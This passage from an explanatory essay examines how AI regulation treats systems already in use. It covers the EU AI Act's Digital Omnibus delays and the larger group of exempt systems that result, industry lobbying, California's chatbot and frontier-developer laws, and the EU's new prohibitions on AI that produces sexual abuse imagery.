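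Software changes more often than aircraft do, which may limit the exemption. A hiring program that relies on a hosted language model will have to change when the provider retires that model, and regulators may well treat the replacement as a significant change. But the risk of losing the exemption gives the program's maker one more reason to stay on a fixed version of the model for as long as it can.

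### How a delay enlarges the exempt group

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months. The Omnibus also moved the cut-off for exempting systems already on the market to the same new date. If companies launch 50 such systems a month, the delay exempts 800 more, unless they later change significantly or serve public authorities. For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus postponed the cut-off by two years but the duties by only one.

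Companies may also launch systems early to qualify. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that companies have the most to gain from doing this with the riskiest systems, "because those are the ones that have most obligations". This was a prediction, and he gave no count of systems rushed to market. A company has to weigh the saving against the drawbacks of selling an unfinished product that it cannot redesign freely.

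The EU said it delayed the duties because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. This is a reasonable argument for postponing the duties but a much weaker one for also moving the cut-off. Legislators could have started the duties in December 2027 and still applied them to every system launched after August 2026, whose makers had known since 2024 that rules were coming. The 800 extra systems in the example would then have had to comply once the standards were ready.

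The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, objected in 2021 to exempting AI systems already on the market, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. They repeated their concern in January 2026. A fixed period to adapt would address the two usual arguments for such exemptions, which are that they avoid disrupting services people rely on and spare makers from rules they could not have foreseen. The AI Act already gives such a period to older general-purpose models and to systems for public authorities.

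### Who wanted looser rules

Makers of AI have more to gain from influencing a rule than any one member of the public does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation therefore often serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Campaigners think this happened with the Omnibus. Soares reports that, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's count, business groups accounted for 69 per cent of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations for 16 per cent.

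The count shows who had access, but not what they changed. Companies that have to follow a rule will naturally ask for more meetings about it, and the standards were in fact late. Industry also did not get everything it wanted. The Commission had proposed ending the requirement for providers to register systems they judged not to be high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that this would give providers an incentive to claim exemptions unduly, and the final law keeps the requirement but shortens the register entry.

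In August 2025, AI industry backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund for US elections with commitments of more than $100 million. It favours one national AI policy over separate state laws. Congress had already considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though the threat of a lawsuit may make legislators more cautious.

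Early deployment only partly explains spending like this. Popular products gave these AI companies revenue and investors to protect, much as sellers of leaded petrol had a market to protect. But the AI companies are also defending products they have not yet built, which they would have reason to do even if ChatGPT had never been released.

States passed laws anyway. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to services already running as well as new ones. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The harm these rules address was easy for voters to understand. Trump's order told officials to leave child-safety laws out of the state laws they would ask Congress to override.

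California had passed another law a few weeks earlier. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents, and issue a public report when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. A developer can meet these duties without changing a model that people already use, which may help explain why Anthropic, one of those developers, supported the law.

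### Laws that followed public release

Public release also gave legislators reasons to act. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted systems mainly by their intended use, which suited a hiring program better than a chatbot that people can use for almost anything. EU governments had begun drafting rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, but its release made this gap in the proposal obvious. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for much fuller duties on the developers of such models. ChatGPT's success very probably also helped to bring about the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held in November 2023. That month the British and American governments announced institutes to test advanced models.

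Most of these measures targeted future systems. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* observes that the first wave of AI policy, including the EU Act and the British institute, focused on checking systems before release. It argues that such checks are not enough, and notes that people bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. In December 2026 the EU's high-risk rules were still a year from taking effect, so they had not yet required anyone to change any system.

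Laws have forced changes to AI systems already in use mainly when they regulate a company's current conduct, as the GDPR and California's chatbot law do. Parts of the AI Act also do this. For example, its exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover practices the Act prohibits. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some AI systems. The Office can order a provider to correct a breach and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until it complies. A company that takes in €10 million a day could owe up to €500,000 a day.

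The newest prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, came from experience with deployed systems. They cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the Omnibus cites the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason for the change. A provider whose system can make this material must have reasonable safeguards and correct reported misuse. Under the law, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. The law may therefore require more of a company that hosts its model than of one that published the weights.
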